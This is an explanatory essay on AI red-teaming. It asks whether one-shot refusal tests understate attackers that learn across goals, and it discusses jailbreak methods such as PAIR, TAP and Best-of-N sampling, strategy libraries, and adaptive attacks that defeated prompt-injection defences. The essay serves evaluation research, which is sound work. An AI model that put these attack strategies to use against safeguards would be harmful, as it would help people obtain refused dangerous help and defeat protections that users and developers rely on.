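# Whether red-teaming attackers that accumulate experience make one-shot safety evaluations obsolete

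## What a one-shot evaluation measures and what an attacker can remember

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Their developers also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with a chemical weapon, and many add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Users began to find jailbreaks soon after the first chatbots reached the public.

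Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone with bad intentions does. Human testers still do some of this work, but language models now write many of the attacks and grade many of the answers. Red-teaming began as a search for examples of what can go wrong, but developers and researchers increasingly also want a number they can use to judge whether a new model refuses more reliably than the last one or a competitor's.

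The cheapest way to get such a number is a one-shot evaluation. The evaluator sends each harmful request to the model once, or with a set of prompts fixed in advance, and reports how often the model gave in. Anyone can repeat the test on next year's model. But the result only describes how the model responds to someone who doesn't build on earlier attempts. An attacker who finds a way of phrasing a request that works for one purpose can reuse it for another purpose or on another model, or share it with other people, and software can now do the same without human help. Whether developers can still learn anything about such attackers from the one-shot number depends on exactly what it counts and what the attackers carry over.

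### The parts of a refusal test

Every refusal test starts from a list of *goals*, the harmful requests or forbidden outcomes that the attacker tries to obtain. Two public lists are often used. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench and describes it as 500 harmful instructions, though *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and other later papers report 520. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 goals in seven categories of harm. Of these, 110 involve an image, leaving 400 for text-only tests.

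Mazeika and colleagues based their requests on the usage policies of four AI companies, then dropped or changed those that many people would make for innocent reasons. This filtering matters because answers to harmless requests can be counted as successful attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined another list, of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, and found that it included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts on that list had counted as successes without any attack, which probably reflects the list more than the models.

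The *target* is the model or system under attack, including any safeguards used in the test. Even a small change in set-up makes it a different target. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one small Llama model from Meta, with and without a system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The attack succeeded on 77% of goals with the message and 47% without it.

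The *attack* turns a goal into the text that the target receives. The simplest test uses no attack, and the target gets the bare request.

The last component is the *judge*, usually another language model, which labels each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. Mazeika and colleagues trained theirs to count an answer as a success if the target clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if the resulting code would not run, so that an incompetent model would not pass for a safe one. Judges make mistakes. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 pairs of prompt and answer, and found agreement of 66% to 88%. They chose Llama Guard, which wrongly accepted 7% of the failed attacks and missed 47% of the successful ones, because they preferred a judge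 that errs on the side of "no jailbreak".

### Counting successes

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds within the allowed budget. Take N goals and k tries per goal, and let z(i,t) be 1 if the judge accepts try t on goal i, and 0 if it does not. Then

ASR@k = (1/N) · Σᵢ max( z(i,1), z(i,2), …, z(i,k) )

Because the rate takes the maximum over k tries, one success counts as much as k successes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this makes the name a little misleading, since the rate counts goals, and an attacker who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth gets full credit for that goal. A one-shot evaluation is the case k = 1. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate slightly differently, as the share of prepared test prompts that succeed for a given goal. They also have the target always output its most probable next piece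 of text, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. With one prompt per goal, the two definitions agree.

The k in ASR@k counts different things in different papers. Wen and colleagues report ASR@10 with ten calls to the target per goal. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports ASR@5, but each of the five tries is a whole run of up to 20 calls. Its query budget is therefore up to 100 calls per goal, ten times that of Wen and colleagues.

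Differences of this kind can decide a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 result in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older attack had 31%. The new attack was scored on the most promising of 392 answers for each goal, while the old one was scored on a single answer. A 1% chance of success per answer becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The result therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Their general rule is that two success rates can support a claim about safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and the goals and the judge measure those quantities well.

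Extra tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, a problem that Beyer and colleagues raise about attacks with many tries. With Llama Guard's 7% error rate, ten failed tries on one goal would produce at least one false success 52% of the time if the errors were independent, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. Real errors are surely not independent, and a judge seldom mistakes a flat refusal for a success, so the true figure should be much lower, but a long attack still needs a more accurate judge than a single question does.

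Errors by the judge can also distort a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally weak targets, where attacks succeed on half the goals for each and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge leans towards false alarms on one target and towards misses on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46% on average. Chance adds further uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 goals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58% at the 95% confidence level, and most public lists have only 100 to 500 goals.

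### Where an attacker can keep experience

An attacker is *adaptive* if it changes its attack in response to the target or its defence. An adaptive attacker does not necessarily accumulate experience, because it may soon lose what it learns. Whether it keeps that information depends on where it stores it.

An attacker's shortest-lived memory is the record of a single attack, which holds the prompts already tried on this goal, the target's answers and the judge's scores. The attacker that Novikova and colleagues built keeps a compact summary instead, with a note on each failed attempt and why it failed, even after removing that attempt from the conversation the target sees. The five runs behind their ASR@5 are independent, so the notes from one run do not help the next.

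A store shared across goals lasts longer. It usually holds *strategies*, which are ways of attacking that fit many goals, such as role-play, rather than particular prompts. Wen and colleagues' attacker tallies how well each strategy has done on each category of harm and uses the tally to choose what to try first on the next goal. AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system, also builds a library of strategies as it works through its requests.

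An attacker's experience can also be stored in its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains a language model to attack using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. On refusal tasks, the attacker's reward rises as the target's answer gets closer to a maximally harmful one. This type of attacker can use what it learned in training from the start of each new goal, without needing notes.

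Finally, attackers can use knowledge that people share in papers, code and forum posts. Wen and colleagues gave their attacker 16 starting strategies that they distilled from such sources. Results from Chao and colleagues give an idea of how well second-hand knowledge works by itself. They took ten of the most successful templates from a public jailbreak site and applied each one unchanged. On average, a template succeeded on 56% of goals against Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, on 20% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on 3% against GPT-4, and on none against Llama 2 or two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The low rates may be partly because developers can read the same site.

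A *learning attacker* uses any of these routes to carry lessons from earlier goals or targets into later ones. A *memoryless attacker* starts every goal from scratch, even if it adapts while working on that goal.

### PAIR and TAP: adapting within a goal

The two best-known automatic attackers are memoryless in this sense. Chao and colleagues designed PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It works by repeated refinement:

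1. An attacker model receives the goal and an empty history, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers that prompt, without seeing any earlier ones.
3. A judge marks the answer. If it is a jailbreak, the attack ends.
4. Otherwise the prompt, the answer and the mark go into the history, and the attacker model writes an improved prompt.

Refining a prompt over many steps helped little. Most successes came at the first or second step, and very long conversations got stuck in loops. Chao and colleagues therefore run 30 separate streams of three steps each, for at most 90 calls per goal, and no information passes between streams. Out of 100 goals, PAIR succeeded on 88 against Vicuna, with an average of ten calls per success. It succeeded on 48 against GPT-4, 4 against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

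TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, replaces the single line of refinement with a search tree. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the ten highest-scoring prompts survive, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no discarding. On 50 AdvBench goals, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90%, with an average of 28.8 calls to the target per goal, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 39.6. Much of TAP's success depends on branching, since removing it lowered the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%.

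So TAP searches well, but the root of each tree has an empty history. If TAP needs 40 calls to find what works on the first goal, it starts the second without that information.

Both attackers do start with some knowledge, though, because people wrote their instructions and included examples of promising approaches and explanations of why they might work. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples in one experiment, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna dropped from 93% to 76%. A memoryless attacker may thus benefit a good deal from experience that its designers gathered earlier, since "memoryless" describes only what the attacker adds during the test.

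Another of their results suggests how much useful information PAIR discards between goals. For every goal, PAIR divides its streams among three kinds of instruction: role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. Role-play alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. An attacker that recorded which kind of instruction succeeded would have detected this pattern after a handful of goals and tried role-play first from then on.

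### A worked example with 16 strategies

An invented example shows how a tally could save an attacker attempts. The attacker knows 16 strategies. The target resists 15 of them completely, and the other works every time on every goal, but the attacker does not know which one it is.

A one-shot evaluation that picks a strategy at random for each goal succeeds with probability 1/16. On 100 goals, it will find about six failures to refuse, which looks respectable.

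A memoryless attacker tries the strategies in random order until one works. The right one is equally likely to come anywhere from first to sixteenth, so the attacker needs (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 tries per goal on average, or 850 tries for 100 goals. A learning attacker also needs 8.5 tries on average for the first goal, but it then reuses the strategy that worked, so each of the other 99 goals takes one try. Its total is 8.5 + 99 = 107.5 tries, about an eighth of the memoryless attacker's total.

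The contrast is starker when the attacker may try only once per goal, as in the one-shot evaluation. The learning attacker tries a different strategy on each goal until one works. It fails on 7.5 goals on average before that, then succeeds on all the others. Its expected success rate is 92.5%, while the target's one-shot score is 6.25%.

If the working strategy is instead chosen at random, separately for each goal and with all 16 equally likely, the one-shot score is still 6.25%. But remembering that strategy 7 worked on the first goal doesn't help the learning attacker with later ones, so it needs an average of 8.5 tries for each goal and 850 for the whole list.

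The two targets have the same one-shot score, but one takes almost eight times as much effort to attack as the other. They differ in how far a strategy that works for one goal also works for others. The evaluator's log would show this difference, since every success on the first target comes from the same strategy, but the score doesn't include that information.

Sharing can also be partial. Suppose that a fraction s of the goals yield to one common strategy and that chance picks the working strategy for each of the others, as before. An attacker that has already identified the common strategy tries it first every time. The first try then succeeds with probability s + (1 − s)/16. When it fails, the attacker has 15 strategies left and needs eight more tries on average. The expected number of tries per goal works out at

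8.5 − 7.5s

which gives 8.5 with no sharing, 1 with complete sharing, and 4.75 halfway. The attacker also has to pay for finding the common strategy in the first place. With complete sharing that costs 7.5 extra tries, however long the list is, so the average is 1.75 tries per goal on a list of ten and 1.075 on a list of a hundred. A test with few goals will make learning look less useful than it is.

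Real targets lie somewhere between the extremes, probably nearer to fully shared success. Vicuna's 82 out of 88 is one sign of this. Wen and colleagues provide broader evidence. They tried each of their 16 strategies once per goal on eight targets, using both goal lists. The best single strategy for each combination of target and list succeeded on 54.0% of goals overall, and all 16 together succeeded on 72.6%. If success were completely shared, the two figures would be equal. One strategy reached about three quarters of the goals that all 16 reached, although they picked the best one with hindsight and it differs from target to target.

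### Level and order

A developer can want two things from a one-shot score. One is the *level*, meaning whether a low success rate in one shot implies a low success rate for a learning attacker with a stated query budget. In the example with complete sharing, it clearly does not. On a real target, an attacker with more calls will usually do better whether or not it learns, so isolating the effect of memory requires comparing the learning attacker with a memoryless one that has the same budget, goals and judge.

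One-shot scores can also rank models in the wrong order. This matters because a buyer or a regulator could still use scores that were all far too low if they ranked the models correctly. In the example with 16 strategies, suppose target A has one working strategy, the same for every goal, while target B has two working strategies per goal, with a new pair picked at random each time. In one shot, B looks twice as weak, because an attack succeeds 12.5% of the time against B and 6.25% against A. But a learning attacker needs an average of 17/3, or about 5.7, tries per goal against B and barely more than one against A, because it can reuse the strategy that worked.

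The first large test of attacks that carry over had a similar result. Zou and colleagues used open models and 25 goals to develop short strings of text that weaken refusals, then added the strings to 388 other goals on commercial models they had not used to develop them. The strings are a simple form of experience from other goals and targets. The table gives the share of goals that succeeded with the bare request and the share on which at least one of several strings worked.

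| Target | Bare request | At least one string works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |

On bare requests, GPT-4 did worst and three models tied for best at zero. Under attack, those three scored 2.1%, 47.9% and 66.0%, and two of them did worse than GPT-4. Bare requests can't rank models that all score zero, and well-trained models often score close to zero on them. The scores in the right-hand column come from several tries per goal, so part of the rise is due to persistence. The models also date from 2023, and their order depends on the attack. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that every attack did badly against at least one model and every model was weak to at least one attack.

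The safety ranking of more recent models can also reverse. Wen and colleagues first allowed their attacker ten calls per goal on AdvBench, and it succeeded on 13.9% of goals against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 41.9% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. After it had developed new strategies from its own failures, with up to 30 calls per goal in total, it succeeded on 62.5% against GPT-5.4 and 51.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so GPT-5.4 went from much the safer of the two to the less safe. The larger budget accounts for some unknown part of that change, which only a run with the same 30 calls and no learning could measure.

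## Twelve defences retested with adaptive attacks

Researchers use one-shot tests on defences as well as on models. The inventor of a filter or training method typically runs a published set of attacks with and without it, and reports how far the attack success rate falls. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this practice, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues recount in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Outside the laboratory, an attacker can study a defence before choosing how to attack it. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 recent defences with attacks chosen this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

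### The defences and their first tests

Two of the defences guard against jailbreaks. The other ten guard against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, for instance, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Three more retrain the model. Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions that appear in data. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that block anything they flag as suspicious. The remaining two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret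 word while it reads the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same actions, the outside text is probably causing them.

Designers had mostly tested the twelve defences on fixed lists of attack strings, or with automatic attacks that used little computing power and were not tailored to the defence. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate of 2%, for example, came from the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. Data Sentinel's designers had also tried some adaptive attacks of their own, which the defence almost always caught.

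### Fitting the attack to the defence

Nasr and colleagues used four methods. The first, gradient descent, uses a model's internals to calculate which changes to a text make the wanted answer more likely. They tried it on only one defence. For reinforcement learning, they gave an attacker model each defence paper's explanation of how the defence works, along with a scoring rule written for that defence. The attacker model had five attempts per session and 32 sessions per goal, and training adjusted its weights between sessions. The search method kept a pool of candidate attacks, which a language model rewrote using the target's responses and a critic's scores out of ten, with up to 800 calls to the target per goal. Against detectors, the method also had access to the detector's confidence. The fourth method was a contest for human attackers.

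Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%, and Circuit Breakers failed on every HarmBench goal tested. With Data Sentinel in place, the attacker could still make the model do a different task from the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The search results cover seven add-on defences on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives success rates for AgentDojo's fixed attack and for the search, with each defence applied to two models.

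| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

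With GPT-5 Mini, results from the fixed attack didn't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. Results from the search did, although with 80 scenarios each figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack gave some indication of how the defences ranked, since PIGuard tied for best on it and was also the best under search. But MELON had the same perfect score on the fixed attack and was no better than Protect AI under search. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

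The human contest had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, which covered five of the defences and ten models. Participants wrote the text to inject and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. Participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the search also tried, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

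These human figures depend heavily on whether one counts submissions or challenges. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions worked, whichever underlying model was used. That rate makes the defence look strong, but counting by challenge makes it look like a complete failure.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios an injection could not change such a plan, so the attack would have failed, though this design suits only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that control an agent's actions, in which the attacker knows the rules and may also try to trick the user into approving something. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker got past every defence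 that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This approach works best when the developer knows exactly which secrets must not come out.

### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers who study image classifiers had been through the same cycle. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier gets it wrong. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how each change to the image affects the classifier's error. Many proposed defences stopped this attack only by making the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker with another method could find them.

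In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven had this weakness. Their attacks worked around it and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Under attack, the six classified at most 9% of images correctly. One of the other two defences trained the classifier on new attacks throughout. It still classified 47% of images correctly, which was consistent with its designers' claims.

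In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) told designers to state which attackers a defence should withstand, assume that those attackers know how it works, and then try as hard as possible to break it. They described tests with non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Attackers that accumulate experience risk the same mistake, because an attack that is saved and replayed unchanged soon becomes another fixed test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The search results above suggest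 that language models have since weakened that conclusion, though the best human attackers still did better in 2025.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) brought the same idea to language models in 2024 in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They adapted their attack to each model, but not to each request, and succeeded on all 50 of their AdvBench goals against leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 judged the results, and about 20% of the successes it reported on one older Claude model were false.

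Their attack on a small Llama 2 model is an early case of reusing what worked on one goal to attack another. A hand-written template alone succeeded on none of the goals, and adding a random search for a helpful string of text raised the success rate to 50%. When they started the search on hard goals from a string that had worked on an easier one, the rate reached 100%. Part of this gain comes from extra searching, since the hard goals benefit from calls already made for the easier one. But the result suggests that a success on one goal can help with others.

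### Adaptive Adversaries: counting the later rounds

Nasr and colleagues compared fixed attacks from one source with adaptive attacks from another. A cleaner comparison uses one attacker and changes only how many of its attempts count. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios for this purpose in *Adaptive Adversaries*. In one scenario, the target reviews conference papers and should reject a weak one, while the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its notes and must not reveal it.

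The attacker is a language model that gets up to 15 rounds. It sees its earlier attempts, the target's responses and the scorer's verdicts, but the target starts each round with no record of earlier ones. Jain and colleagues used each of three models as both attacker and target, and ran 945 contests. They then rescored the records as if each contest had stopped earlier.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
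|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues reported 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds in their conference abstract, before they revised the scoring. Success was still rising at the last round, so 15 rounds isn't a natural limit either.

Large differences between the models were also not visible in the first round. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Opus, 6 against GPT-5.4 and 3 against Gemini. With the conference papers, they succeeded in 26 of 60 against Gemini and at most one against each of the others. The overall order of Opus and GPT-5.4 is much less certain. The gap between them at 15 rounds could be due to chance, and it reverses to 15% for Opus and 11% for GPT-5.4 under a broader scoring rule that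 counts any appearance of a forbidden text.

Some of the rise from round 1 to round 15 would happen without any adaptation. Across all three targets, 3 of the 945 first attempts succeeded. If each round independently had that chance of success, the attacker would succeed within 15 rounds in about 4.7% of contests (1 − (1 − 3/945)¹⁵ ≈ 0.047). The actual figure was 11.4%. Three successes are too few to rely on, so Jain and colleagues tested the effect of adaptation directly on three scenarios. They gave two versions of the attacker 15 attempts each and hid the earlier attempts and responses from one. The version that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none.

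The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it shows that 15 informed attempts are much more effective than 15 uninformed ones. But all of that information came from the same goal. PAIR and TAP also have this kind of memory, and they don't carry it over from one goal to the next.

In a separate experiment, an attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the target started afresh each time, but 17 of 54 when the target also kept the conversation. The benchmark's standard rules therefore suit an attacker who can keep opening new sessions that the defender doesn't link to one another.

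### Separating memory from knowledge, effort and tries

Fixed attacks can clearly make a defence look much stronger than it is. But the retest of the 12 defences doesn't show that accumulated experience made the attackers more successful, because it gave them more knowledge of the defence, computing power, tries and feedback than the original tests allowed, all at once. The reinforcement learner may have carried lessons between goals in its weights, as later attackers such as GPT-Red do, and human contestants surely remembered earlier challenges, but the headline success rates don't measure how much that helped.

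The word "adaptive" is ambiguous, and *PIPETTE* (2026) usefully splits it into "defense-adaptive", for an attacker that knows how the defence works, and "iterative-adaptive", for one that changes its attack from query to query. In the retest, the search against MELON with a Llama model behind it succeeded on 76% of goals without being told about the defence and on 95% with a full description. An attacker could be adaptive in both senses without carrying anything it learned from one goal to the next.

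Kurakin and colleagues compared the same attacker with and without memory between goals, which the earlier studies had not done. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes while they work on a goal, with at most 320 calls to the target between them. It can also draw on a store of strategies. After each success, a language model checks whether the winning attack fits a strategy already in the store and, if not, writes a new entry. The researchers turn memory between goals off by freezing the store, or on by letting it grow during the test, and keep the rest of the attacker the same.

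The test has 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a user. The attacker's goal is to make the agent call one unrelated tool, such as a health log when the user wanted to book a tutor. The goals are harmless so that a model can't pass just by recognising something dangerous. The table shows results against one target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each row changes one thing. "Prepared" means the researchers filled the store beforehand by attacking an older Gemini model.

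| What changes | What stays the same | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model, from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon | 150 calls, prepared store, frozen | 27% | 66% |
| Calls per goal, from 150 to 320 | Argon as attacker, prepared store, frozen | 66% | 90% |
| Memory between goals, from off to on | Argon as attacker, 150 calls, store empty at the start | 65% | 95% |

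All three changes matter. For the stronger attacker, memory added at least as much as doubling the calls. The weaker attacker also gained 30 points from memory, going from 9% to 39%. With 100 scenarios, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The source of the experience also mattered. The prepared store, which held lessons from an older model, raised the weaker attacker from 9% to 27% but the stronger one only from 65% to 66%, which is no measurable gain. The stronger attacker apparently benefited much more from lessons from the model it was attacking.

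This is good evidence that memory between goals can matter, but the setting probably favours memory. Every goal has the same form, a single tool call, so a strategy that works once is likely to work again, and the shared fraction s from the 16-strategy example should be high. Harmful requests that range from malware to chemistry may have fewer strategies in common. Google DeepMind also switched off the separate filters that normally protect its Gemini models, and the comparison covers only one target.

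Kurakin and colleagues also report that fixed injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks saved from a large human contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The only adaptive attacker whose code they could obtain and rerun succeeded on 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its filters on. Their own attacker succeeded on 34% of goals against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, when Argon was also the attacker and was allowed the full 320 calls. The three weaker Gemini attackers never succeeded against it within 150 calls. A low score from an adaptive test can therefore go out of date when a better attacker model appears.

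### Are these budgets realistic?

A developer could object that hardly anyone attacks a system this way. Most people who try a jailbreak don't have 800 calls per goal, a description of the defence, a detector's confidence scores or a crowd competing for $20,000. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 search steps. A live service can also suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, a risk that attackers in a test don't face.

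The objection is partly fair. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that a defence needs reasonable limits on its attacker, and that anyone who claims to have broken it must stay within the limits its designers stated. A defence meant only to stop casual misuse hasn't failed if a well-funded laboratory breaks it. But its designers must state the limit, as *AttriGuard* (2026) does by testing against an attacker that knows about the defence and has 200 evaluations per case.

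Most successes also took fewer calls than the maximum budgets allowed. In the search against the AgentDojo defences, the median number of calls to the first success was between 14 and 46 for defences running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 38 and 110 for those running on GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude goals on which the search failed. Progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 calls. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* needed no more than 15 messages, which a patient person could type in an afternoon.

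Experience weakens the objection further, because one attacker can reuse what another's search found. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful sequences of messages and replayed them word for word, with no attacker model to adapt them. The sequences succeeded again in 67% of trials on the model they came from and in 12% on the other two. Transfer was very uneven. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini, while those from Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 on GPT-5.4. The replays used the same scenarios as before, so they provide little evidence about new goals. But for a known goal on a known model, an attacker who is limited to 15 messages and has a copy of the right ones has a good chance of repeating what took another attacker a long search.

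## R3: what an attacker gains by remembering refusals

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much repetition alone would achieve before attributing a higher success rate to the attacker's memory.

### What repetition achieves

Suppose that each try on a goal succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

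1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A target that refuses 99 times out of 100 looks safe in a one-shot evaluation, but if each try is independent, an attacker who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

This formula applies to a single goal, whereas an evaluation reports an average over many. Suppose each try succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. The average success rate for one try is again 1%. But 100 tries succeed on nearly all of the weak tenth and none of the other goals, so the attack success rate stops at about 10%. Putting the average into the formula gives the highest rate possible for any mix of goals with that average, and the true rate falls further below it the more the goals differ.

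The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, close to the measured result, and 99% with 100, well above it.

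With this many tries, the choice of judge can double the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 AdvBench requests to a small Llama 2 model without any attack. Asking once produced no successes. After 100 tries, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases found a success on every request, while a language model that also checks whether the answer is specific and convincing found one on half of them. Some of the 100 answers were incoherent or off topic, and the first judge accepts those too.

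### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends the same request up to 10,000 times, with random changes to its letters and capitals, until a judge flags an answer as harmful. The attack doesn't use earlier failures to choose the next change. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of 159 HarmBench goals, 100 altered copies succeeded on 41%, and 10,000 succeeded on 78%. Against GPT-4o, 10,000 copies succeeded on 89%. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand to remove false successes.

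Much of the success came from the random changes. With 500 tries per goal, altered copies succeeded on 56% of goals against GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for unaltered copies. But when the researchers sent a successful copy again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

The success rate rose smoothly enough with more tries that Hughes and colleagues could use the first 1,000 to predict the rate on text requests after 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They used a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of tries doubles.

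That shape is odd, because the formula for a single goal makes failure shrink exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data and found that individual goals do follow the exponential. The average failure rate shrinks more slowly because a few goals have tiny chances of success on each attempt and take far longer to achieve than the others. One small Llama model had no such group of difficult goals, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

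The stubborn goals are also the reason that a short test is hard to extrapolate. A goal that yields on 0.5% of tries has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries, but it will almost certainly yield within 1,000. A forecaster who treats it as impossible will predict too low a rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the chances vary across goals, and then project the success rate from n tries to a larger number N:

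ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

A try here is one complete attempt. The exponent α comes from the estimated spread of success chances across goals, and it is small when many goals have chances close to zero. If attacks have succeeded on 80% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 92% at 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the method that assumes each goal's true success rate equals its observed rate.

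Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

Forecasts far beyond the data remain risky. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested small open models with up to 10,000 tries, and the results suggest that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows, so no single power law fits the whole curve.
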